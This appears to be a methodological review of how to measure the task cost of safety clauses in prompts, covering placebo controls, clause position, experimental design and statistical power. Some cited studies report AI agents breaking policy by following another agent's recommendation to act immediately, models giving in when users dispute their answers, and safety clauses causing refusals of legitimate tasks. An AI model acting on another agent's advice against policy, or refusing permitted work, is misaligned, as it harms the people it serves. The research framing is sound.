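Any text of this length lowers the score by 4 points when placed just before the question, and the safety clause lowers it by another 7. An experimenter who tested the placebo at the top and the safety clause before the question would get a difference of 10 points, 3 of which would come from moving any text of this length. If both are tested in the same slot, the difference is correct for that slot, but it ranges from 2 to 7 points depending on the slot.

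### What happens when an instruction moves

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, varied the position of one instruction in a coding agent's file of project instructions. The instruction was to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan measured the share of functions that began this way, which was zero without the instruction.

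McMillan found that neither the instruction's position in the file (p = 0.83) nor the file's length (p = 0.16) had a statistically significant effect on how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied. In a 250-line file, the model complied in 67.7% of functions with the instruction at the top, 63.2% a quarter of the way down, 64.0% in the middle, 64.0% three quarters of the way down and 61.8% at the bottom. With the instruction at the top, compliance was 60.0% in a 25-line file, 65.2% at 100 lines, 67.7% at 250 and 64.0% at 500.

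McMillan concludes that the design rules out position effects above about 6 points, which seems too strong. Six points is roughly the margin of error on a difference between two positions. The top beat the bottom by 5.9 points, so the interval for that comparison runs from about zero to 12. The true gap is probably smaller than 5.9, since this was the largest of ten comparisons, but the study doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter when measuring a safety clause. The file was also only two or three thousand tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about agents whose contexts are far longer.

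In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with up to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Each prompt listed its constraints in random order. The absolute correlation between a constraint's position and its success averaged 0.029. Later constraints did slightly better in lists of 3 and 11, and earlier ones in lists of 5 and 10. Vasileva reasonably concludes that coming first or last gives no systematic advantage.

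But a correlation of 0.029 can amount to a difference of several percentage points. Suppose a list has five constraints and the model meets half of all constraints. A correlation of r then implies that the pass rate changes by r × 0.5/√2 per position, or about 1.4r from first to last. If Vasileva correlated position with individual passes and failures, 0.029 is a difference of about 4 points, and the largest correlation, −0.073 in lists of five, is about 10.

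These correlations also pool all 15 models, so opposite position effects may cancel out. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports position effects separately for seven models writing emails, reviews and similar texts under up to 20 constraints. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed earlier constraints more often, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude followed later ones more often. The advantage for early constraints may be partly an artefact of list length. The rate for position 16, for example, comes only from prompts with at least 16 constraints, where nearly all the models did worse, while the rate for position 1 also includes shorter lists. This would lower the rates for late positions for every model, so the results for Mixtral, Gemini and Claude are more convincing evidence of a position effect.

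The effect of position can also vary by instruction. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, found that older models generally did better with the hardest constraints first. When the researchers reversed an easiest-first list, Llama-3-8B's compliance with rules about the language of its answer rose from 28% to 67%, but its compliance with rules about content fell from 81% to 75%. Vasileva shuffled the constraints to keep such effects from distorting her results. Her near-zero correlation is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' findings, because an average over 36 types of constraint can stay flat while some types gain from an early position and others lose. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) likewise reports no consistent relationship between position and compliance across models, in lists of up to ten instructions.

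Moving rules from the system prompt to the user's message can also change compliance. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested this with an identical block of 160 rules. Compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and didn't clearly change for Sonnet 5. Because developers often train models to give system prompts more authority than user messages, the move can change the rules' authority as well as their position. It is therefore best studied separately from the clause's position within the system prompt.

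Order can also matter a lot for demonstrations, which are example conversations in a prompt. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that examples of unsafe compliance weakened refusals most when they came last. Changing the order made a difference of about 35, 19 and 13 points in three models and almost none in a fourth. These results are a poor guide to the effect of moving a 40-word clause, because the prompts contained dozens of examples, each up to 2,000 characters long, so reordering them moved far more text. Examples also show the model a pattern to continue, and the most recent ones may influence what it does next especially strongly.

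A single rule in a file, a shuffled list of rules and a long run of examples could therefore produce different answers even with the same model. The studies also summarise the effect of position differently. McMillan compares average rates, Vasileva looks for a steady trend, and Dai and Patel compare whole arrangements. A test for a steady trend would miss the effect in a model that follows the first and last instructions well but those in the middle poorly.

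### Does compliance predict task cost?

All of these experiments measure whether a model follows an instruction or imitates an example. None estimates how the position of a safety clause changes the score on legitimate tasks. McMillan recorded the share of each task's tests that passed, and found no detectable relationship between that share and compliance after allowing for differences between tasks. But adding a comment is much less likely to interfere with programming than deciding whether to refuse.

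*SCOPE* (2025) reports task scores for an agent given extra guidelines meant to help it. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, accuracy was 32.7% without guidelines, 46.1% with them in the system prompt and 41.2% with them in the user prompt. Despite the lower score, the agent made fewer errors while working when the guidelines were in the user prompt (1,000, against 1,461 in the system prompt). The paper suggests that it followed them too strictly there and stopped early. If so, the placement that makes an agent follow an instruction most closely may not give the best task score. But the percentages fit a set of 165 tasks, so the two placements differ by only eight tasks, which could easily be chance.

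Position can also affect an outcome that the instruction doesn't mention. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give in when a user disputes their answer. They moved a request for a concise answer out of the user's objection and into the original question, without rewording it. After the move, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 5.1 points less often. Qwen3-4B gave in 0.7 points more often, and a further test confirmed that any effect on it was too small to matter by a standard set in advance.

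On multiple-choice questions, they similarly moved an instruction to reply with a single letter. Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. Neither change is reliable on its own, and the instruction's wording also changed slightly, but the difference between the models is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0059). Position probably matters because an instruction in the objection directly limits the next reply. Llama-3.1-8B's median reply was one character long when the single-letter instruction was in the objection and 284 characters long when it was in the question.

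Gupta and colleagues also tested a filler sentence of matching length, but only in the objection, not in the question. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change came from moving the instruction and how much from making one message longer and the other shorter. Separating the two effects would require testing the filler in every position where the instruction appears.

### Random slots, Latin squares and full crossing

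The experimenter starts by listing the slots where a developer might put the clause. These are usually between parts of the prompt, such as after the role or before the formatting rules. A slot shouldn't split a list or change what the clause refers to. For instance, "Follow the rules above" means something different at the top of the prompt.

The simplest design is to pick a slot at random for each run, with equal probability and regardless of the arm. It's better to draw one slot per task and use it for both the safety clause and its placebo, so that they differ only in content. With 500 tasks and five slots, each slot gets about 100 tasks, but 90 or 110 would be normal, and one slot may get more of the hard tasks. In McMillan's experiment, compliance ranged from 45% on one programming task to 84% on another, so an uneven mix of tasks could easily look like a position effect. McMillan avoided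 this by running every task ten times in each condition.

Another fix is to shuffle a list containing each slot exactly 100 times and assign one entry to each task. Purpura and colleagues used a more elaborate method because they were ordering many constraints at once. They generated every order for sets of up to three constraints and random orders for larger sets, then sampled 4,000 of the 765,472 resulting prompts. Their sampling balanced the number of constraints, but the positions only approximately.

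A Latin square balances positions exactly by making each item appear equally often in each place. *Argus* (2020), a paper on planning experiments with people, gives an example with four conditions, where testing every order takes a multiple of 24 people but a Latin square takes only a multiple of four. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) presented ten types of therapy to language models in ten orders, using a Williams square, which is a Latin square that also balances which item comes directly before which. It ran each order three times for each of 15 cases, making 450 runs per model. The extra balancing is useful when all the items are in one prompt, but unnecessary when each run contains a single clause.

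An experimenter can use the square to assign wordings of a safety clause to slots. In this example, A to D are four paraphrases, and the experimenter has randomly divided the tasks into four equal groups.

| Task group | Top | After the role | After the tools | Before the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

Each cell is a separate set of runs with one clause in the prompt. The tasks in group 1 run once with wording A at the top, once with wording B after the role, and so on. Every group gets each wording and each slot once, and the matching placebos follow the same plan. Each task needs four runs per arm, compared with 16 if every wording went in every slot. However, only one group of tasks has wording A just before the question, so a low score there could be due to that combination or to something about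 those tasks.

Fully crossing position with arm means testing both the safety clause and its placebo in every slot, for every task. With five slots and one wording, that takes ten runs per task, plus one without a clause. It gives a separate P − S for each slot, which shows whether the effect of the safety content changes with position. The Latin square above keeps this crossing and saves runs only on the wordings.

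Some experiments keep the order of instructions fixed. *TCARD* (2026) switched 15 short instructions on and off, three at a time, without changing their order, and scored Llama-3.1-8B on 200 GSM8K problems with each combination. Fixing the order keeps the number of prompts manageable and is reasonable if the final prompt will use the same order, but the results don't show which instructions would help in a different order.

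### When is the average useful?

If P<sub>k</sub> and S<sub>k</sub> are the placebo and safety scores in slot k, the average residual difference over K slots is

D = (1/K) Σ(P<sub>k</sub> − S<sub>k</sub>).

The average loss across slots is the expected loss if someone puts the clause in one of the listed slots at random. In the made-up example at the start, the average is 4 points, although the losses in the individual slots are 2, 3 and 7. Adding more slots near the top would probably lower the average. The average is also misleading if the clause lowers the score by 4 points in one slot and raises it by 4 in another, because the two effects cancel to zero.

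The average across positions is still the right figure for a general claim about a safety rule that different developers will put in different positions. If the experimenter knows how often developers use each position, weighting the results accordingly makes the average more realistic. As with wordings, the experimenter should report the result for each position alongside the average.

When the experimenter divides the tasks among five slots, the estimate for each slot is less precise than the average across slots, with a standard error about √5, or 2.2, times as large. If the average has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between two slots has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a 4-point gap between them could easily be chance.

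A deployed prompt normally has one fixed order, so its developer should use most of the runs to measure the residual difference in the slot the clause will occupy, with the placebo in the same place. If the loss looks too high, the developer can try other slots, but then needs to measure the best one again with new runs, as with the best of several wordings.

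## How are the arms combined and how large must the experiment be?

The full design runs the same tasks in three arms: no clause, K wordings of the placebo, and K wordings of the safety clause. Each clause goes in a random slot, and the experimenter repeats the runs. With 2,000 tasks, 30 wordings of each clause and five slots, running every combination once takes 602,000 model calls, or 301 per task.

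Most of those calls are unnecessary, because the experimenter needs averages over wordings and slots, not a score for every combination on every task. A smaller design assigns each task two of the 30 clause-placebo pairs and a random slot for each pair. The model attempts the task once with each of the two safety clauses, once with each of their placebos, and twice with no clause. That makes six calls per task and 12,000 in total, and each pair still covers about 133 tasks.

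*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to keep such an assignment balanced. The procedure picks one of the wordings with the fewest runs so far, then one of the least-used tasks not yet tried with that wording, and repeats until the budget runs out. Random draws would probably leave some wordings with very few tasks. A placebo experiment can assign clause-placebo pairs in the same way and take the slots from a shuffled list.

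### A model for the scores

The scores from this design aren't independent. Those from one task share its difficulty, and those from one wording share whatever that wording does to the language model. A mixed model is a regression that accounts for both. It has fixed effects for conditions that matter in themselves, such as the arm, and random effects for items that stand for a larger population, such as tasks and wordings. Leidinger and colleagues recommend mixed models for research on prompts. One suitable model is

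score = α<sub>arm</sub> + π<sub>slot</sub> + t<sub>task</sub> + d<sub>task, arm</sub> + w<sub>wording</sub> + e.

| Term | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| α<sub>arm</sub> | Fixed | The average score in that arm |
| π<sub>slot</sub> | Fixed | How far scores in that slot are above or below the average over slots |
| t<sub>task</sub> | Random | How easy the task is, whichever arm it is in |
| d<sub>task, arm</sub> | Random | How far this task departs from the arm's usual effect, for example because the model refuses it only with the safety clause |
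| w<sub>wording</sub> | Random | How far this wording raises or lowers scores compared with other wordings in its arm |
| e | Random | Variation between runs of the same prompt |

The residual difference is α for the placebo arm minus α for the safety arm. The arm without a clause has no slot or wording, so π and w are zero there. If the loss may depend on the slot, the experimenter adds a term for each combination of arm and slot.

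A logistic model is more common for right-or-wrong scores, but it expresses effects as changes in log-odds, which the experimenter then has to convert. A linear model gives the difference directly in percentage points and works well enough for averages over many tasks.

Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, compared 20 types of prompt with a baseline by having five inexpensive language models rank products, news and other items for 1,600 users. They fitted a linear mixed model with prompt type as a fixed effect and user, language model and accuracy measure as random effects. This suits choosing among these particular prompts. But the emotional prompt, for instance, had only one wording, so the results can't show how well emotional appeals work in general.

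Their statistical model lets language models differ in average accuracy but not in how they respond to each prompt. But ReAct, a prompt that tells the language model to alternate between observations, thoughts and actions, improved accuracy by 12.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 5.8% for GPT-4.1 mini, and lowered it by 13.8% for GPT-4o mini. Because the statistical model has no term like d for each combination of prompt and language model, it will tend to understate the uncertainty about how ReAct would do with other language models.

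The average change with ReAct across all five language models was −0.3%, yet it was significantly better than the baseline in the mixed model. Kusano and colleagues suggest that the two stronger language models may have influenced the estimates more, but this is hard to reconcile with a balanced design, in which the fitted difference should equal the plain difference between averages. Comparing the two differences is also useful in a placebo experiment. If the fitted residual differs much from the plain P − S, the experimenter should find out why before reporting either.

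### Where the standard error comes from

The experiment uses a sample of wordings and a sample of tasks. Both limit how precisely it can measure the residual difference, because other wordings or tasks would have given a somewhat different result.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the wording effects w. The average effect of K wordings then has variance σ²/K. The placebo and safety arms each have their own K wordings, so together they contribute a variance of 2σ²/K.

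For the tasks, the experimenter subtracts each task's safety score from its placebo score. The task's difficulty, t, cancels out of this difference. What remains varies from task to task because of d and the noise between runs. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, their average over n tasks has a variance of s²/n. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives the approximate standard error of the residual difference:

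SE = √(2σ²/K + s²/n).

Slots add nothing as long as each clause shares a slot with its placebo and the loss is similar in every slot.

The first term assumes that the effects of a safety wording and its placebo are uncorrelated, but close matching should make them similar. If their correlation is r, the first term becomes 2σ²(1 − r)/K, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it. The simpler formula is therefore somewhat conservative for well-matched pairs.

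### A worked example

Suppose a language model scores 70.0% with no clause, 68.8% with the placebos and 67.2% with the safety clauses. The simple contrast is 2.8 points and the residual difference is 1.6 points. Suppose also σ is 1.5 points and s is 25 points. The table shows how precise the residual is in four versions of the experiment. The last column gives the chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is 1.6 points.

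| Wordings per arm (K) | Tasks (n) | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance of detection, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.19 | −2.7 to 5.9 | 11 |
| 8 | 500 | 1.35 | −1.0 to 4.2 | 22 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 0.94 | −0.2 to 3.4 | 40 |
| 30 | 2,000 | 0.68 | 0.3 to 2.9 | 65 |

Only the largest experiment gives an interval that excludes zero, and even an experiment of that size would fail to detect a true difference of 1.6 points about a third of the time.

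With one wording per arm, the first term alone gives a standard error of √(2 × 1.5²), or 2.1 points. Running more tasks cannot bring the total standard error below that, so the experiment would almost always miss a true difference of 1.6 points. With eight wordings per arm, the minimum standard error is 0.75 points.

The residual is also harder to measure than the simple contrast. The arm without a clause has no wordings to sample, so the first term for N − S is σ²/K instead of 2σ²/K. With eight wordings, 2,000 tasks and the same s, the interval for the simple contrast runs from 1.3 to 4.3 points. An experimenter could therefore be confident that adding the clause lowers the score but not know whether the safety content contributes to the drop.

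These intervals use the usual multiplier of 1.96, which is appropriate when σ is known. But the experimenter has to estimate σ from the wordings tested, and eight per arm is a small sample. A standard correction for this widens the third interval slightly, to between −0.3 and 3.5.

The table also simplifies by holding s fixed at 25 points. If every task runs with every wording, going from 8 to 30 wordings gives nearly four times as many runs to average per task, which would lower s and make the last interval narrower than 0.3 to 2.9. In the plan that gives each task only two pairs, s stays about the same as K increases. Raising K from 8 to 30 then takes no extra model calls, only the work of writing and checking 22 more pairs.

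### Choosing the number of wordings

A pilot can provide a rough value for σ. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose how many wordings to test. The experimenter first runs an inexpensive language model on the benchmark with many rewordings (100 in the paper's tests). The experimenter then draws many smaller sets from these and finds the smallest set size at which a set's average falls within a chosen margin of the full average with a chosen probability. The paper suggests a margin of 1 point and a probability of at least 90%, and applies the same test to the variance.

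The required number of rewordings varied with both the benchmark and the model. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so the small model gave a safe estimate for the large one. However, both models come from the same family, and the tests didn't involve safety clauses. If a small model rarely refuses and a larger one refuses often, the σ measured on the small model could be far too low for the larger one.

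Lior and colleagues report variances on MMLU that correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points or less for four of the five models they evaluated, and 5.6 points for the fifth. A σ of 1.5 is therefore plausible, but some models could be far more sensitive to wording. With a σ of 5.6 and eight wordings per arm, the standard error would be at least 2.8 points. Rewording a single clause may well matter less, because their rewordings also changed things like the answer labels and spacing.

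σ also depends on the breadth of the benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points. The differences were much smaller when averaged over all 57 subjects, presumably because a template that did badly in one subject did well in another. A pilot could therefore overstate σ if its tasks are narrower than the benchmark's, or understate it if they are broader.

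PromptEval is a method for estimating how scores vary across many prompts from a small share of the possible runs. It models the log-odds of a correct answer as the prompt's quality minus the question's difficulty. The fitted model then predicts the results for prompt-question combinations that were not run. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates with the compute of two ordinary runs of the benchmark, although the extremes of the distribution needed more data than the middle.

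PromptEval could estimate the spread across safety wordings from relatively few runs, but in its model a worse wording lowers the odds of success by the same factor on every question. A strict safety wording may instead cause refusals on a few risky-looking tasks and have no effect on the rest. Estimating the average over wordings doesn't require the model, because a balanced assignment already gives each wording about the same number of tasks.

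### Choosing the number of tasks and runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with the other term, s²/n. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set and gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. In his example, which compares two language models, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions when s is 33 points. One model's answers under two similar prompts should agree more often than two models' answers, which would make s smaller.

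Miller's formula has no term for wordings, because he treats the prompt as given. Adding eight wordings per arm with a σ of 1.5 raises the requirement in his example from 969 tasks to about 1,900. In general, 80% power requires a standard error of δ/2.8, where δ is the true difference, so

n = s² / (δ²/7.85 − 2σ²/K).

For the 1.6-point difference in the worked example, this gives about 3,500 tasks with 30 wordings per arm. With 13 or fewer wordings per arm, the part in brackets is negative, so no number of tasks would be enough.

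Repeated runs help by reducing s. Adapting Miller's formula to two prompts,

s² = ω² + (v<sub>P</sub> + v<sub>S</sub>)/R,

where ω² is the variance of the true differences between tasks, v<sub>P</sub> and v<sub>S</sub> are the average run-to-run variances in the placebo and safety arms, and R is the number of runs per task in each arm. More runs shrink only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

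Adding tasks usually helps more than repeating runs, because it reduces the effect of both the true differences between tasks and the noise. Suppose s² is 625, with 225 from true differences and 400 from noise. Doubling the runs per task lowers s²/n by about a third, whereas doubling the tasks halves it for the same number of model calls. Repeats are most useful when the benchmark is small and the experimenter can't get more tasks.

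*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three runs per prompt in tests of refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs matched it for 95%. This is good advice for deciding whether a model refuses a particular request, but it matters less for an average over 2,000 tasks, where one run per task still gives an unbiased estimate of the refusal rate. A second run is still worthwhile because it lets the experimenter estimate the noise between runs.

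Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the experimenter wants to study the model at that temperature. In his example, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. The average score can also change. For a safety clause, the sensible temperature is the one the developer uses.

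### Comparing task by task

The standard error formula uses these task-by-task differences, so the analysis is paired. In the worked example with 2,000 tasks and one run per task in each arm, treating the placebo and safety scores as unrelated samples would raise the task part of the standard error from about 0.56 to 1.5 points. An unpaired analysis would need about seven times as many tasks to reach the same precision as the paired one.

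The gain depends on how consistently the model performs when it repeats a task. With one run per task in each arm, an s of 25 points means the verdict differs between the two arms on about one task in 16. In *WatchPoint*, 11.5% of verdicts differed between two arms that should have been identical, which corresponds to an s of 34 points from noise alone. At that rate, reducing s to 25 would take about two runs per task in each arm.

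The analysis has to treat all the runs on one task as a cluster. If the experimenter runs 500 tasks with eight wordings and five repeats, each arm has 20,000 scores. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of about 0.5 points for P − S, but the choice of wordings alone contributes 0.75 points. The mixed model avoids this mistake because it has terms for tasks and wordings.

Tasks can also come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs in one software project. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading tests. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H.

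Those figures are for single scores, and the adjustment may be smaller for paired differences, since a hard passage is hard in both arms. But a safety clause can affect a whole group at once. If one passage is about poisons, the model may refuse every question on it. The experimenter should therefore add a random effect for the group that can differ between arms, as d does for tasks.

### Testing a claim of "no cost"

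A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the safety content is harmless. In the worked example, the interval from −1.0 to 4.2 includes both zero and a loss of 4 points.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, say 2 points. They then run two tests, one to rule out a loss of 2 points or more and one to rule out a gain of 2 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the experimenter can claim that any effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

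Showing equivalence takes a large experiment. With eight wordings and 500 tasks, the 90% interval extends 2.2 points on either side of the estimate, so it can't fit within a 2-point margin. With 2,000 tasks, it would fit only about 38% of the time even if the true difference were zero. Using 30 wordings per arm raises that to about 80%.

If the developer cares only about losses, only the upper end of the 90% interval has to be below the margin. With 30 wordings and 2,000 tasks, the interval in the worked example runs from 0.5 to 2.7 points. The experimenter could report that the residual is above zero and below 3 points, but couldn't claim that it is below 2. So a difference can be statistically significant and still small enough for the developer to accept.

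The margin should reflect what a loss would mean for the product, and the experimenter has to choose it before seeing the scores. Otherwise, someone who gets an upper limit of 2.7 points could then decide that a loss of 3 points is acceptable.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A written plan, dated before the first scored run, should specify the margin, the tasks, the clause-placebo pairs, the slots, the number of runs and the mixed model, with the residual difference as the main result. Three language models and four benchmarks give 12 residuals. If the tests are independent and all the true differences are zero, the chance that at least one residual is significant at the 5% level is about 46%. The plan should therefore identify the most important comparison or include a correction for the number of tests.

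The plan also has to say how to score outputs that contain no usable answer. In the experiment by Kusano and colleagues, Microsoft's phi-4 failed to return a ranking 16.6% of the time with the baseline prompt and 46.1% of the time when the prompt repeated the question, largely because the prompts were too long for it. After five failed retries, the researchers used a random ranking. Dropping those cases would have meant comparing the two prompts on different sets of users. In a study of safety clauses, dropping refusals as missing data would hide one of the main ways a clause can lower the score. A refusal of a legitimate task should count as a failure, and any retries should follow the same rule in every arm.

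The experimenter may not know σ and s well enough to fix the size of the experiment at the start. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating software-engineering systems built on language models, recommends adaptive sampling, which means continuing until the estimate reaches a preset precision or the budget runs out. The target could be a standard error of 0.7 points. The stopping rule must not depend on whether the interval excludes zero, because an experimenter who keeps checking and stops at the first significant result will report a nonexistent effect far more than 5% of the time. With eight wordings per arm and a σ of 1.5, extra runs alone could never bring the standard error down to 0.7, so the plan should include spare clause-placebo pairs as well as spare tasks.

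Any ranking of the individual wordings is best treated as exploratory. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes when evaluation conditions change, especially on small budgets. In the smaller plan, each wording runs on only about 133 tasks. If s is 25 points, variation among tasks alone gives the loss for a single pair a standard error of more than 2 points, which is larger than the spread between wordings in the example.

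## What have placebo-controlled prompt experiments found?

Researchers have used placebo text to study several kinds of prompt content, including messages from other AI agents, feedback on failed programs and worked examples. These experiments don't measure the task cost of a safety clause, but they do show how much of a simple contrast a placebo can account for. Let N, P and S now be the results with no added text, with the placebo and with the real text. The placebo's share of the total change is

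(N − P) / (N − S).

The share is 0% if the placebo changes nothing and 100% if it has the same effect as the real text. It can also be negative or exceed 100%. In the data-science skills experiment, for instance, it was 1.4/0.8, or 175%, though neither drop was distinguishable from chance.

### Messages between agents

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) tested how one AI agent's message changes what another agent does. In the larger version, two specialist agents and a coordinator discuss a workplace task, such as a payment, and the coordinator sends a recommendation to a fourth agent, the executor. The executor picks one of three scripts: check the policy's conditions and then act, act immediately, or do nothing. Software then runs that script in two simulated situations, one risky and one benign, that differ in one fact, such as whether someone has approved the payment. The executor can break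 the policy only in the risky situation.

The other agents ran only once per comparison, so everything before the executor's step was identical across the three arms. The executor then received the real recommendation, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. The main experiment used 48 tasks, four models and five repeats, for 960 comparisons. In a separate set of 12 tasks, the executor needed information that only the real message supplied.

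| Outcome | No message, % | Placebo, % | Real message, % | Placebo's share, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, four agents | 1.0 | 5.0 | 21.4 | 19 |
| Policy violations, two agents | 0.9 | 4.7 | 31.7 | 12 |
| Benign tasks completed, four agents | 55.9 | 65.9 | 96.5 | 25 |
| Benign tasks completed, two agents | 56.9 | 66.7 | 97.1 | 24 |
| Safe completion, executor needs the message | 14.6 | 22.1 | 88.7 | 10 |

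Most of the change in every row comes from the content of the real message. With four agents, violations were 16.4 points higher with the real message than with the placebo (95% interval 13.1 to 19.5). The placebo also raised both violations and completed tasks, as you would expect if receiving any message makes the executor less likely to do nothing.

The placebo's share ranges from 10% to 25% within this one study, so subtracting a typical published share from another study's simple contrast would be a mistake.

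The placebo's share also depends on what counts as "no text". In a follow-up with 959 of the coordinators' recommendations, the violation rate was 22.7% with the real message and 6.3% with neutral text of the same word count. Zhu also included two arms in which the executor couldn't use the recommendation. The rate was 4.2% when the message was masked and 1.7% when it arrived only after the executor had committed to an action. The placebo's share is 11% measured against the masked message and 22% against the late one. The two arms may differ because the executor can tell that a masked message exists. An experimenter testing a safety clause faces a similar choice between deleting the clause and leaving an empty "Safety" heading in its place, which may have different effects.

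The average effect of the real message also combines two opposite effects. In the follow-up, 713 recommendations were for the executor to check first and 219 were for it to act immediately.

| Recommendation | Violations with the real message | Violations with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Check first | 0 of 713 | 39 of 713 |
| Act immediately | 218 of 219 | 21 of 219 |

Compared with neutral text, the real message lowered violations by 5.5 points when it recommended checking and raised them by 90 points when it recommended acting. The overall difference of 16.5 points doesn't describe the effect of either kind of message. An ensemble that mixes "avoid" clauses with "refuse if unsure" clauses has the same problem.

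This mixture also makes it hard to compare models. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended immediate action in its 240 messages, and its violations didn't rise. Qwen3 Next recommended it in 78 of 240, and its violations rose by 31.7 points. Each model received messages it had written itself, so the experiment can't show whether Qwen3 Next follows bad advice more readily or just gives more of it.

The choice of neutral text seems to have mattered little here. On a subset of 192 recommendations, Zhu tried neutral messages with different vocabularies, and each gave a difference of 18.8 points from the real message. However, the tasks are synthetic, and no human reviewers checked whether the scenarios were realistic.

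### Feedback on failed programs

Programmers often show a model its own failed program and ask it to try again. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested which parts of that prompt help, using three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each of the 290 cases paired a model with a programming problem it had not solved in eight earlier attempts. The model got four new attempts in each arm. A case counted as solved if at least one new program passed both the public tests and a further set of tests that never appeared in any prompt.

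| Added to the problem | Average prompt length, characters | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 406 | 26 |
| An instruction to correct the failed solution | 478 | 23 |
| Facts about failed tests | 655 | 15 |
| The failed program and the instruction | 1,290 | 8 |
| The program, the instruction and generic placebo bullets | 1,476 | 11 |
| The program, the instruction and facts about failed tests | 1,483 | 26 |

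One experiment added either facts or a placebo to a prompt containing a failed program and an instruction. The facts were up to six test results that the program got wrong, and the placebo was the same number of generic statements about requirements. Adding the facts raised the number of solved cases from 8 to 26, while adding the placebo raised it to 11. The placebo accounts for 3 of the 18 additional cases, or 17%. The 15-case difference between the facts and the placebo is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests).

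If N is instead the prompt with nothing added, the simple contrast for the full feedback is zero, since both prompts solve 26 cases. But the placebo version solves 15 fewer, so N − P is 15 cases and P − S is −15. The facts help by as much as the rest of the feedback hurts, and an experimenter without the placebo arm would see no effect. The same cancellation could hide a loss from a safety clause. Although their totals are equal, the full-feedback prompt and the prompt with nothing added each solved 20 cases that the other didn't.

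İşcan is cautious about what the placebo comparison proves. The two prompts differ in length by only seven characters on average, but the study didn't match their exact token counts, and the facts contain numbers and code-like notation that the generic bullets lack. The 15 extra solutions are therefore good evidence that something specific to the facts helps, but part of the benefit could come from their form.

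The harm from showing the failed program is harder to explain. That prompt adds the program and the instruction "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution," which make it nearly 900 characters longer than the bare problem. The instruction alone lowered the total from 26 to 23, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The remaining fall from 23 to 8 could come from the program or from the extra length. İşcan acknowledges this and says separating the two would require meaningless code-like padding of the same length.

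The advantage of facts over placebo was also less stable than the main result suggests. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the model solved three with the placebo but not the facts, and one with the facts but not the placebo. Four cases are too few to show a reversal. A later follow-up on 69 cases is more informative, although İşcan hadn't preregistered it. İşcan chose problems where the model's best earlier attempt had passed at least a third of the public tests, because the feedback had looked most promising there. The model solved six more cases with the factual feedback than with the bare problem (p = 0.073), but only one more than with the placebo.

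In that follow-up, the placebo's share is 5/6, or 83%. With the placebo prompt, which contained the failed program and generic bullets, the model solved 15 fewer cases than with the bare problem in the main sample, but five more in the follow-up. A nearly correct program may be a useful starting point even without facts about its errors, while a badly wrong one may mislead the model. If so, an incidental effect measured on one set of tasks could have the opposite sign on another.

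In *Form, Not Content?*, a controller chose how to prompt a 1.5-billion-parameter model after each failure, based on the errors the model had made. The table shows the results for 40 hard cases, scored only on public tests.

| Prompt | Cases solved, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a controller that doesn't update | 7 |
| Error feedback from the updating controller | 10 |
| Placebo with the error content removed | 12 |
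| Placebo with errors from a different problem | 8 |

Real feedback led to three more solved cases than the baseline, which met the study's preset threshold for that comparison. But the content-free placebo led to five more than the baseline. The placebo's share of the real feedback's gain is 167% with the content-free placebo and 33% with errors from another problem. An experimenter who tested only the second placebo could have concluded that most of the gain came from relevant error content.

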